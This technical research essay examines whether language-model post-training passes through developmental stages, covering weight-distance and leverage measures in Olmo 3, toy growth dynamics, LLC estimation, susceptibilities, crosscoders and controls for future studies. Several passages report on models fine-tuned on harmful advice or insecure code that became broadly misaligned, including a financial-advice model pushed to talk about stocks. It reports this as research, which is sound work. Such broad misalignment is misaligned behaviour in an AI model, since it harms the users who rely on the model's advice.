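Narrow fine-tuning may also differ from ordinary post-training in a way that makes sudden changes more likely or easier to see. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data to compare models' activations before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens and found that it still reflected the fine-tuning topic. When they amplified this difference in a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about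 high-growth stocks.

They tested 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including six of Turner and colleagues' misaligned ones. A language-model agent that saw these differences and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the differences did so in 39 per cent. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

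Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about the same topic, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that topic on every input. In models trained on false facts, cancelling the shift worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, improved them on ordinary web text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, although some models then learned the false facts less well. They ran these two experiments only on false-fact models, so the explanation may not fully apply to emergent misalignment.

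The examples in a narrow dataset pull consistently in one direction, which suits a rank-1 adapter because it has only one direction to move. The varied conversations used in instruction tuning pull in different directions, so a turn like the one near step 200 might not occur or might be lost among other changes. Researchers could test this by gradually mixing ordinary conversations into the harmful advice and checking whether the turn disappears before the misalignment does.

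## How the timescales differ, and why

The narrow fine-tuning runs that produce emergent misalignment last a few hundred updates, whereas pretraining a current open model takes more than a million. The difference in length between post-training and pretraining depends on the unit used to measure it, so the choice of unit matters when judging whether a post-training run is long enough for a developmental stage.

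### One model in several units

*Olmo 3* gives the settings of every pipeline step, and *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures how far each step moved the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model. The table covers the Think version. Distance is the size of the change in the weights as a percentage of the size of the weights.

| Step | Tokens | Updates | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
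| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 1.41 million | 92% (last million updates) |
| Midtraining and long-context training | 150 billion | about 60,000 | 37% |
| SFT | 45 billion | about 45,000 | 15% |
| DPO | under 5 billion | about 1,200 | 0.04% |
| RLVR | under 24 billion | 1,400 | 0.08% |

(Midtraining and long-context training continue next-token prediction on selected data and longer documents. The limits for DPO and RLVR assume that every answer had the maximum length. SFT made two passes through its data, so if its token count covers only one of them, it had about 90,000 updates.)

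Pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens as SFT and made about 31 times as many updates, but moved the weights only about 6 times as far. RLVR may have processed half as many tokens as SFT, yet it moved the weights less than a hundredth as far.

The order of the stages can also depend on the measure. In the Instruct version, DPO made about 2,000 updates and RLVR at most 1,800, but RLVR moved the weights further (0.11 per cent against 0.09). In wall-clock time, the SFT runs for the 32-billion-parameter Think model took 36 hours, while the final reinforcement-learning runs took about five days. The developers later continued the best of these for another 21 days.

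Distance is also a poor guide to how much behaviour changed. Shiromani estimated the change in a model's next-token predictions by expanding the KL divergence to second order,

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ,

where Δ is the change in the weights and F, the Fisher matrix, describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction of change. Dividing by the same quantity for a random change of equal size gives what Shiromani calls leverage. It was about 5 for the Think model's SFT, 410 for its RLVR and 3,300 for its DPO. Since the divergence grows with the square of the distance, DPO changed the predictions nearly twice as much as RLVR did, although it moved the weights half as far. (This assumes that random changes had about the same effect at the start of each step, which is reasonable because the two starting models are almost identical.)

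For long stretches of pretraining, leverage on ordinary prose was about 1, meaning that a random change of the same size would have affected the model's predictions on that text about as much. Much of the 92 per cent may therefore be random drift caused by noisy gradients. Leverage was often higher on mathematics and code, where the model was presumably still improving.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared the two steps by behaviour and found that OLMo-3's DPO changed persona effects about as much as its SFT did, despite the enormous difference in distance. DPO changed the effects by 0.87 of their size before that step, and SFT by 0.89.

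Post-training moves the weights only a small distance partly because its learning rates are low. The last 814 updates of Olmo 3's main pretraining run moved the weights by 2.7 per cent, about 33 times as far as all 1,400 updates of RLVR. The learning rate during those pretraining updates was about 30 times higher than RLVR's. Distance is only roughly proportional to learning rate, since DPO's peak rate was about a twelfth of RLVR's but DPO moved the weights half as far.

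When researchers match the conditions more closely, the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning shrinks. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), where both kinds of training used the same number of steps and amount of data, reinforcement learning changed Qwen2.5-32B's weights by 0.14 per cent and SFT by 0.35 per cent. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports changes of similar total size in versions of Qwen3-14B. So the objective alone probably doesn't explain the nearly two-hundredfold gap in Olmo 3.

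DPO and RLVR do not obviously have too few updates for a structure to form. For Olmo 3's batch size and passage length, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads form after about 0.9 billion tokens, or 210 updates. This estimate extrapolates the formula to an unusually large batch, but even several times as many updates would fit within Olmo 3's RLVR run. DPO and RLVR differ from pretraining in how far each update moves the weights and in what the model has already learned.

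### A mechanism already present and one nearly absent

The earlier two-weight example shows why the starting point matters. Let the product of the weights, u = ab, stand for the strength of a mechanism, and let its target be s instead of 1. If the weights start out equal, the growth equation becomes

du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. The time taken to get from u₀ to u is

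t = (1/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

Suppose the mechanism is nearly absent at the start, with u₀ = 0.001 and s = 1. It reaches half the target at t = 3.45. If it is already present, with u₀ = 0.5 and s = 0.6, it closes half the remaining gap to the target at t = 0.66.

The linear approximation fixes the kernel, a² + b², at its starting value of 2u₀. The error then decays exponentially, as in any lazy training run with squared loss, and half the gap has closed by t = ln 2/(2u₀). This gives 0.69 for the mechanism already present, which is close to the true value, and 347 for the one nearly absent, which is about a hundred times too long.

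| t | Nearly absent | Linear approximation | Already present | Linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.566 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.589 | 0.586 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.007 | 0.597 | 0.595 |
| 4 | 0.749 | 0.009 | 0.599 | 0.598 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.011 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

The mechanism already present changes smoothly and almost linearly, fastest at the start, while the one nearly absent stays on a plateau for a long time and then jumps. Growth speeds up only while u is below half its target, so a mechanism that starts at or above that level has no plateau, whatever the size of the gap. For example, starting from 0.5 with a target of 1, half the gap closes at t = 0.55.

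The same training rule can therefore change one mechanism as the near-linear view predicts and take another through something like a stage. This would fit a model that re-weights many old mechanisms during post-training and occasionally forms a new one. It also fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models regained a suppressed ability sooner than a model that had never learned it.

A run that stopped at t = 2 would leave the nearly absent mechanism at 5 per cent of its target, and a researcher could easily conclude that training doesn't produce it. Cutting the learning rate to a thirtieth would make the plateau last thirty times as many updates. The Bayesian account has a similar implication, since a run can end before it reaches the critical sample size.

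This example is only an illustration. It is too simple to model transformers, in which many mechanisms share billions of weights. The result also depends on the optimizer. If Adam moved both weights at the same constant speed, as it roughly does early in training, u would grow with the square of time. The nearly absent mechanism would still start slowly, but without the long exponential plateau. We also can't tell from the example which mechanisms a base model nearly lacks.

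### Schedules, checkpoints and changing data

Stages are harder to recognise in short runs because the learning rate may change throughout. In Olmo 3's pretraining, the learning-rate warm-up took 2,000 updates, or 0.14 per cent of the run. In its DPO, the warm-up took 10 per cent of the run, and the rate then fell linearly.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which retrained OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, used a similar schedule for DPO, with a 10 per cent warm-up followed by a linear decay to zero. About 72 per cent of the learning rate summed over the run falls in the first half. A quantity that changed steadily per unit of learning rate would appear to start slowly, speed up and level off when plotted against updates. The developers' schedule explains this stage-like pattern, so the pattern fails the fourth working test.

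One way to account for the learning-rate schedule is to plot the measurement against the accumulated learning rate. Another is to repeat the run at a constant rate, as Shiromani did for OLMo 2's DPO. At the same distance from the start, leverage was within 20 per cent of its value under the original schedule, so the schedule had little effect on it. Reducing the batch from 128 pairs to 8, also at a constant rate, cut leverage to about a quarter.

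Checkpoints can also be too far apart to show a stage. The OLMo 2 study saved DPO checkpoints every 500 updates, and the published DPO recipe lasts 2,955 updates. The warm-up ends before the first checkpoint, and a structure that took 210 updates to form could appear entirely between two checkpoints. Shiromani's results suggest that early DPO deserves closer attention. In two reruns of the recipe, leverage fell from about 3,300 at the first measurement, after 296 updates, to about 1,500 at the end. Later weight changes therefore affected the predictions less than they would have if the early trend had continued.

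Saving more checkpoints isn't enough if the learning rate is still high, because a model usually improves when the rate comes down. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a separate model for each length of training, let the learning rate decay fully, and compared only the final checkpoints. These endpoints are comparable, but they can't show what happened during any one run.

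The learning rate was constant during RLVR in both Olmo 3 and the OLMo 2 study, so the schedule problem doesn't arise there. But the data change as the model learns. In Olmo 3's Think run, answers grew longer and then levelled off, so late updates covered more tokens than early ones. A curve plotted against tokens can therefore have a different shape from the same curve plotted against updates.

The limit on answer length can also affect a plateau. When the developers revised a run that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, they raised this limit from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and stopped excluding answers that exceeded it. The model improved more slowly at first but levelled off at a higher score. The developers also made minor corrections to the loss, so the limit may not account for the whole difference, but the lower plateau evidently wasn't a fixed stage in the model's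 development.

### How the length of pretraining alters fine-tuning

The starting model changes with every additional pretraining token, and more pretraining doesn't always make it easier to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of assistant conversations. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed about as well as the model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

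The checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had both more training and a lower final learning rate. Rofin and colleagues argue that a low final rate makes SFT change features more, which could explain part of the result. To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, reducing the learning rate to zero in every run.

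Adding random noise of a fixed size to a model's weights damaged its predictions on web text more the longer the model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate followed the same pattern. At first the base model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so more pretraining still helped. Past some point the extra damage outweighed the improvement, and that point came earlier at higher learning rates.

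This is good evidence that sensitivity can grow even when the final learning rate is the same, but only in very small models. Springer and colleagues found no such decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens. OLMo-7B had then seen roughly 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so it may not have reached the point of decline.

Qi and colleagues studied models with shorter pretraining. Before SFT and reinforcement learning, these models also had 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining, mostly on mathematics. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems with one answer per problem.

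| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 80 billion | 80 | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1B | 160 billion | 160 | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 1B | 320 billion | 320 | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4B | 80 billion | 20 | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 4B | 160 billion | 40 | 22.0% | 27.8% |

They conclude that the benefits of pretraining level off at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. For the smaller model, quadrupling pretraining from 80 to 320 billion tokens raised accuracy after SFT by only 2 points, and reinforcement learning added 5 to 6 points regardless of how long pretraining lasted. Some scores on other kinds of reasoning fell by about 1 or 2 points between 160 and 320 billion tokens. This decline is much weaker and earlier than OLMo-1B's, and it may have a different cause.

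The larger model's accuracy after SFT nearly doubled between 80 and 160 billion tokens of pretraining. Two measurements can't show whether the change was sudden, but they show that the same post-training can have very different results depending on what the model learned in pretraining.

The kind of pretraining matters too. After SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 6 per cent on school mathematics without continued pretraining and 21 per cent with the best continued-pretraining mixture. Reinforcement learning sometimes lowered performance when there had been no continued pretraining, and it helped more as the amount of continued pretraining increased. In the two-factor example, a higher starting strength would explain this, although the extra mathematics could also have taught the model useful facts.

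Longer SFT can likewise limit what reinforcement learning does afterwards. Qi and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics levelled off after about 8 passes through the SFT data, while performance on other tasks peaked after 2 to 4. Reinforcement learning then added less to the models with the longest SFT. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that excessive SFT moved a small subset of one EvoLM model's weights far from their original values. Later reinforcement learning moved the weights much less and was unlikely to undo the change.

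A developmental stage might appear in post-training after one length of pretraining and not another, because a mechanism that starts out stronger has a shorter plateau. Researchers could test this by applying one post-training recipe to base models with different amounts of pretraining and saving frequent checkpoints. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes suitable base models, taken from several points in one pretraining run, with the learning rate reduced to zero before SFT. If the stage appears sooner in models where the mechanism starts out stronger, that starting strength probably explains the plateau's length. If the stage always appears at the same update, the training schedule is a likelier explanation.

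## Whether methods for finding stages carry over from pretraining

Frequent checkpoints are useful only if researchers can measure something on them that would reveal a stage. Researchers developed most methods for this on models trained from random weights with a single loss. Post-training starts from weights already trained on a different loss, and its objective may include a penalty or depend on answers the model has just written. With LoRA, most of the weights are frozen.

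### LLC curves

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a transformer exactly. Researchers instead disturb the weights around a checkpoint w* and see how much the loss L rises on average:

estimated LLC = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)).

Here n is the number of examples, and β controls how strongly the sampling favours weights with a low loss. The average E is over weights w drawn with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

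where γ keeps the samples close to the checkpoint. The sampler starts at w* and repeatedly takes a small step down the gradient, a small step back towards w*, and a small random step. For a single weight with loss w² and γ = 0, the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), so the formula gives the correct LLC of 1/2.

To find stage boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of estimates and looked for plateaus, where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. A stage is the stretch between two plateaus. They used the same random noise and the same batches at every checkpoint, which made the curve smoother. Researchers can use the method without knowing in advance which mechanism they are looking for. In the regression model, it also revealed clear boundaries that measures of the loss's curvature missed. However, Hoogland and colleagues expect it to detect only large changes,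 and the estimates for their 3-million-parameter model took about 200 GPU-hours.

*From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark for checking the sampler on networks with only linear layers, where a formula gives the true LLC, but no such check exists for transformers.

The estimate also depends on γ. If the loss is aw², the true LLC is 1/2 for any positive a, but the estimate is nβa/(2nβa + γ). With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, this gives 0.49 when a is 100 and 0.14 when a is 1. An estimated LLC can therefore rise because the loss has become more sharply curved, even if the true LLC hasn't changed. This is a particular concern in post-training, where a falling learning rate may alter the curvature.

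### Checkpoints far from a minimum

The LLC is defined at a local minimum. Hoogland and colleagues used the estimator throughout training anyway, and got stable results when γ was large enough. With a smaller γ, the samples sometimes moved to weights with a lower loss.

This problem is worse at the start of SFT, when the model may be near a minimum of the pretraining loss but its loss on the SFT examples can still fall a lot. If the loss is linear with gradient g, the LLC estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, or −4 for a gradient of size 1 and the settings above. The estimate rises towards zero as the gradient shrinks, so an LLC curve that rises early in SFT might show only that the model is approaching a minimum. Researchers should plot the size of the gradient alongside the curve and repeat the estimates with several values of γ.

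Researchers also have to choose which data to use when estimating the LLC. An estimate on pretraining text measures how precisely the weights must fit what the model already knew, while an estimate on SFT examples measures how precisely they must fit the new task. In the gridworld, Elliott and colleagues could compare agents trained on different mixtures by estimating all their LLCs on one fixed mixture, because the policies they compared occupied the same regions of policy space regardless of the mixture. Language model checkpoints are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

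### Rewards, penalties and LoRA

For RLVR, the estimator uses regret instead of loss. Regret is measured from the best achievable reward, which is unknown but cancels when the estimator subtracts the regret at w* from the average regret. Noise is a harder problem. Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly because their gridworld was small. A language model's regret has to be estimated from sampled answers, and 100 pass-or-fail answers at a 50 per cent success rate give a standard error of 5 percentage points. Reusing old answers would save computation, but each would have to be weighted by the ratio of its probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones, and this ratio can be enormous for long answers.

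If training includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, the estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) must include it too. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* used a KL penalty to train a model that was misaligned only on a narrow topic. When training continued without the penalty, the model became generally misaligned. A sampler that ignored the penalty could drift the same way and give the LLC of neither the narrow solution nor the general one.

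Including the KL penalty can itself raise the LLC. Suppose a weight changes the wording of an answer but never its reward. It contributes nothing to the LLC of the reward alone, but it contributes 1/2 once there is a penalty proportional to the square of the weight's change, however small the penalty. Runs with and without a KL penalty are therefore hard to compare. Some recent recipes, such as the one in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), avoid this problem by using no KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

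With LoRA, researchers can sample only the trained weights or all of them. The LLC can't exceed half the number of weights that are free to vary. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the limit is about 65,500 if only rank-16 LoRA weights vary and 8.4 million if the whole matrix does, so LLC values from different ranks aren't directly comparable. The timing of plateaus might still be comparable, but LoRA can affect it too. In a simplified model, *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) found that training took much longer to leave its initial search phase when one parameter was near a critical value. A plateau in a LoRA run may therefore reflect how the adapter interacts with the pretrained weights as much as it reflects the task.

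### Refined LLCs for single components

A small new circuit might barely change the LLC of a whole language model. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore disturbed the weights of one attention head at a time and held the rest fixed. They could also replace the training data with text of a particular kind.

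They applied this to the two-layer text model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. The curves for different heads were similar early in training and then diverged. An algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, and the groups matched what the heads did, such as attending to the previous token or continuing repeated patterns. Two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code. Deleting each head in turn supported this difference, because the head with the higher value on code mattered more for repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters.

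A refined LLC could show whether one head changes during a bounded part of SFT while its neighbours don't. But the definition requires that no nearby setting of the head's weights gives a lower loss on the chosen data. This condition is unlikely to hold at the start of SFT, because developers choose data on which the model can improve. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values, so a small change in one head's curve would be weak evidence by itself.

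### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a component's refined LLC responds to a slight shift in the data. Researchers estimate it from the same kind of samples, as

−Cov(loss added by disturbing the component, loss on the shifted data − loss on the original data).

A positive value means that the shift makes the component more complex. *Structural Inference* (2025) used these responses to separate the induction circuit from other heads in a transformer with 3 million parameters.

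Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, extended the method to the gridworld. They made each starting position slightly more common, measured how six parts of the network responded, and estimated refined LLCs for those parts. In the first phase, when the mouse ignored what it saw, the last two layers accounted for most of the complexity. When the second phase began, the convolutional layers, which process the image of the grid, accounted for most of it instead. This partly fills a gap in the original gridworld evidence, which had not shown where in the network the change happened.

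The susceptibilities also picked out some positions before those positions affected behaviour. In these, the cheese was next to the top-left corner and the mouse was along one of the two walls that meet there. Elliott and colleagues removed these positions from training to test whether they mattered.

| Training positions | Runs | Reached final phase by step 5,000 | Reached it by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
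| All | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image positions removed | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Highlighted positions removed | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

This is strong evidence that the method found something relevant to the transition, because removing the mirror-image positions had no significant effect.

The evidence on whether the final policy replaced the earlier one is less clear. At the start of the final phase, the positions that the corner policy already handled well were a separate group with lower susceptibilities. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the agent kept a simpler routine for these positions. If so, runs that skipped the corner policy should show less asymmetry. But when the researchers pushed the agents' activations towards the opposite direction, resistance was more asymmetric in those runs than in the others. The grouping may instead be a temporary effect of a recent transition.

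Elliott and colleagues propose using susceptibilities in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. Researchers would make a prompt more common, or change the reward for its answers, and measure how each part of the language model responds. They could also study the reward model to see which features of the preference data it treats alike. This might help explain why reward models favour long answers or lists.

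The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. In pretraining, a sample requires little more than one pass through the model, and researchers have applied the method to a model with 1.4 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model must generate new answers for every sample. Elliott and colleagues suggest replacing regret with a quantity that takes less computation, such as a learned estimate of future reward, but they haven't tested this on a language model.

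### Influence over time

Researchers can also look for stages by measuring how much giving one training example more weight would change the loss on another. Lee and colleagues estimate this influence as minus the covariance of the two losses over weights sampled around a checkpoint. They expect it to peak at a transition because the samples then include two competing solutions. If one solution has probability π, the covariance gains a term

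π(1 − π)(difference in first loss)(difference in second loss),

where the differences are between the two solutions. If both losses differ by 0.4, the extra term is 0.04 when the solutions are equally likely and 0.0016 when the odds are 99 to 1.

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on Pythia language models as well as on their small network that learned to classify living things. In Pythia, the influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to change at about step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then weakened. Earlier work had found a similar rise and fall in Pythia's induction circuit. The change in influence was spread over many steps, so it fits the growth of the circuit better than it fits a sharp peak at one moment.

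An intervention gave more direct evidence. In a small language model, induction heads formed much sooner when the researchers gave extra weight to repeated patterns just as the circuit was starting to form. Doing so earlier had less effect.

This method has an advantage over LLC curves in post-training because the covariance is meaningful even when the checkpoint isn't near a minimum. It could also help test for lazy training. With a large γ, the covariance is roughly the inner product of the two losses' gradients, divided by γ. If each example has a single output and the kernel is fixed, the covariance shrinks as the errors shrink, but the size of the correlation between the two losses stays the same. A substantial change in that size would be evidence against lazy training.

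A large γ also keeps the samples from reaching a second solution, and the predicted peak depends on their reaching it. Another problem in RLVR is that the training answers keep changing. Researchers could use a fixed set of answers instead, but these might become less like what the model writes as training continues.

### Effective rank and kernel spectra

Effective rank takes little compute to measure throughout post-training, as the Tülu checkpoints showed. However, the measurement is useful only if the relevant change shows up on the chosen text and at the chosen layer. Web text is a natural choice in pretraining, but it might never activate a mechanism that operates only in chat or in the middle of a long solution.

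A change in effective rank shows that variance has spread out or become more concentrated, but not which directions changed or how the model uses them. The rank stays the same if every direction rotates but keeps its share of the variance. A new direction with 0.1 per cent of the variance would raise an effective rank of 1,000 only to about 1,001, yet it could carry the signal for a new behaviour. But strengthening a few existing directions could lower the rank a lot.

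The eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel are more closely related to what the model can learn next. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* tracked them in a small network learning to add numbers modulo 29. The network first fitted its training examples, then suddenly began to solve new ones around epoch 90. Sorted by size, the eigenvalues had one sharp drop before training, and a second appeared at about epoch 90. The eigenvectors whose eigenvalues were above the second drop matched features of the sum and difference of the two numbers. But they aligned with these features gradually, both before and after epoch 90, so whether the change looked abrupt depended on whether the eigenvalues or the eigenvectors were measured.

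If a base model's kernel already had the eigenvectors that fine-tuning later relied on, this would support re-weighting. It wouldn't prove that pretraining had built a mechanism, since the first drop existed even in the untrained network. Researchers would also have to choose a few outputs to study, because with 256 examples and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the full kernel has about 38 million rows.

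### Feature dictionaries across checkpoints

A crosscoder is a type of sparse autoencoder trained on several models at once. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which studies models trained on a sequence of tasks, explains that a crosscoder has one list of features but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has almost no length at an early checkpoint and a substantial length at a later one, the feature seems to have formed between the two.

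*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to pretraining, comparing up to three checkpoints at a time, such as those after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. It also compared each feature's estimated effect on a task across checkpoints. This second measure is useful for the re-weighting question because a feature can exist at two checkpoints but matter much more at one. But checkpoints that far apart can't show when a feature formed.

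Features that seem new can also be artefacts of the method. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used a crosscoder to compare a base model with its chat version. The standard training loss penalises the length of every feature's direction, so the crosscoder may shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero even though the base model uses that feature. It may also split a shared feature into two copies, one for each model. Most of the features that seemed unique to the chat model were artefacts of these kinds. Training with BatchTopK, which limits how many features are active, produced mostly genuine chat-only features.

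Even a genuine result applies only to the layer and text used to train the dictionary. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained its crosscoders on the middle layer, using 200 million tokens of reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 and 200 million of general text. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) evaluated 48 dictionary variants on 100 held-out prompts and found that outcomes varied considerably with dictionary size and sparsity, so a claim that a feature is new should hold across such variants.

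Researchers can then add the feature's direction to the base model, as in the work on persona features. Success would be evidence for re-weighting, but failure is harder to interpret because the later layers may also have changed, or the dictionary may have captured only part of the signal.

### Where the methods have worked

No published study appears to have used an LLC curve to find a stage in a language model's post-training. Researchers have mostly studied post-training with the methods that are least informative about when a mechanism formed.

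| Method | Pretraining or similar supervised training | Small-scale reinforcement learning | Language model post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC curve | Stages in two small transformers (Hoogland and colleagues) | Stages in the gridworld (Elliott and colleagues) | Not demonstrated |
| Refined LLC | Types of attention head (Wang and colleagues) | Changes in separate layers (Elliott and colleagues) | Not demonstrated |
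| Susceptibilities | Known circuits (*Structural Inference*) | Positions that affect a transition (Elliott and colleagues) | Proposed for RLHF |
| Influence over time | Induction in Pythia and a small model (Lee and colleagues) | Not demonstrated | Not demonstrated |
| Effective rank | Phases in OLMo-2 and Pythia | Not demonstrated | Trends across Tülu's pipeline steps |
| Kernel spectra | A toy arithmetic network (*Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*) | Not demonstrated | Kernels compared, but no stages found |
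| Feature dictionaries | Features at widely spaced checkpoints (*Crosscoding Through Time*) | Not demonstrated | Features before and after training, and across one GRPO run |

### Controls for a post-training study

A sound study needs more checkpoints than most post-training runs provide. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) measured 19 checkpoints over 1,950 steps of reinforcement learning on code, or about one every 108 steps. The earlier estimate for induction heads was 210 updates at Olmo 3's batch size, and a structure that formed over that many updates would span about two of those intervals. Saving a checkpoint every 10 updates would give about 20 measurements of it. Over 1,950 steps, that would produce 195 checkpoints, which for a 7-billion-parameter model would take up nearly 3 terabytes in a 16-bit format.

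Researchers need several seeds to show that a stage recurs. Even if it appears in three runs out of three, the true rate could be as low as 37 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Five out of five raises that limit to 55 per cent. With LoRA, researchers should also vary the rank, in case the shape of the adapter causes a sudden turn. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* tested emergent misalignment at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds for each.

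The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up, and researchers should vary the length of the warm-up to check that the stage doesn't shift with it. A constant rate is already common in RLVR but would require special runs for SFT and DPO. A falling rate is especially a problem for LLC estimates because it lets the model settle closer to a minimum, which can change the estimate even if no new structure has formed.

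Finally, researchers should train the same starting model on unrelated data, with the same number of updates and similar answer lengths, and repeat every measurement. A change that appears in both runs probably comes from fine-tuning in general, like the early shift that Betley and colleagues saw in models trained on secure code as well as those trained on insecure code. In RLVR, the model should also start with a similar success rate on the unrelated problems.
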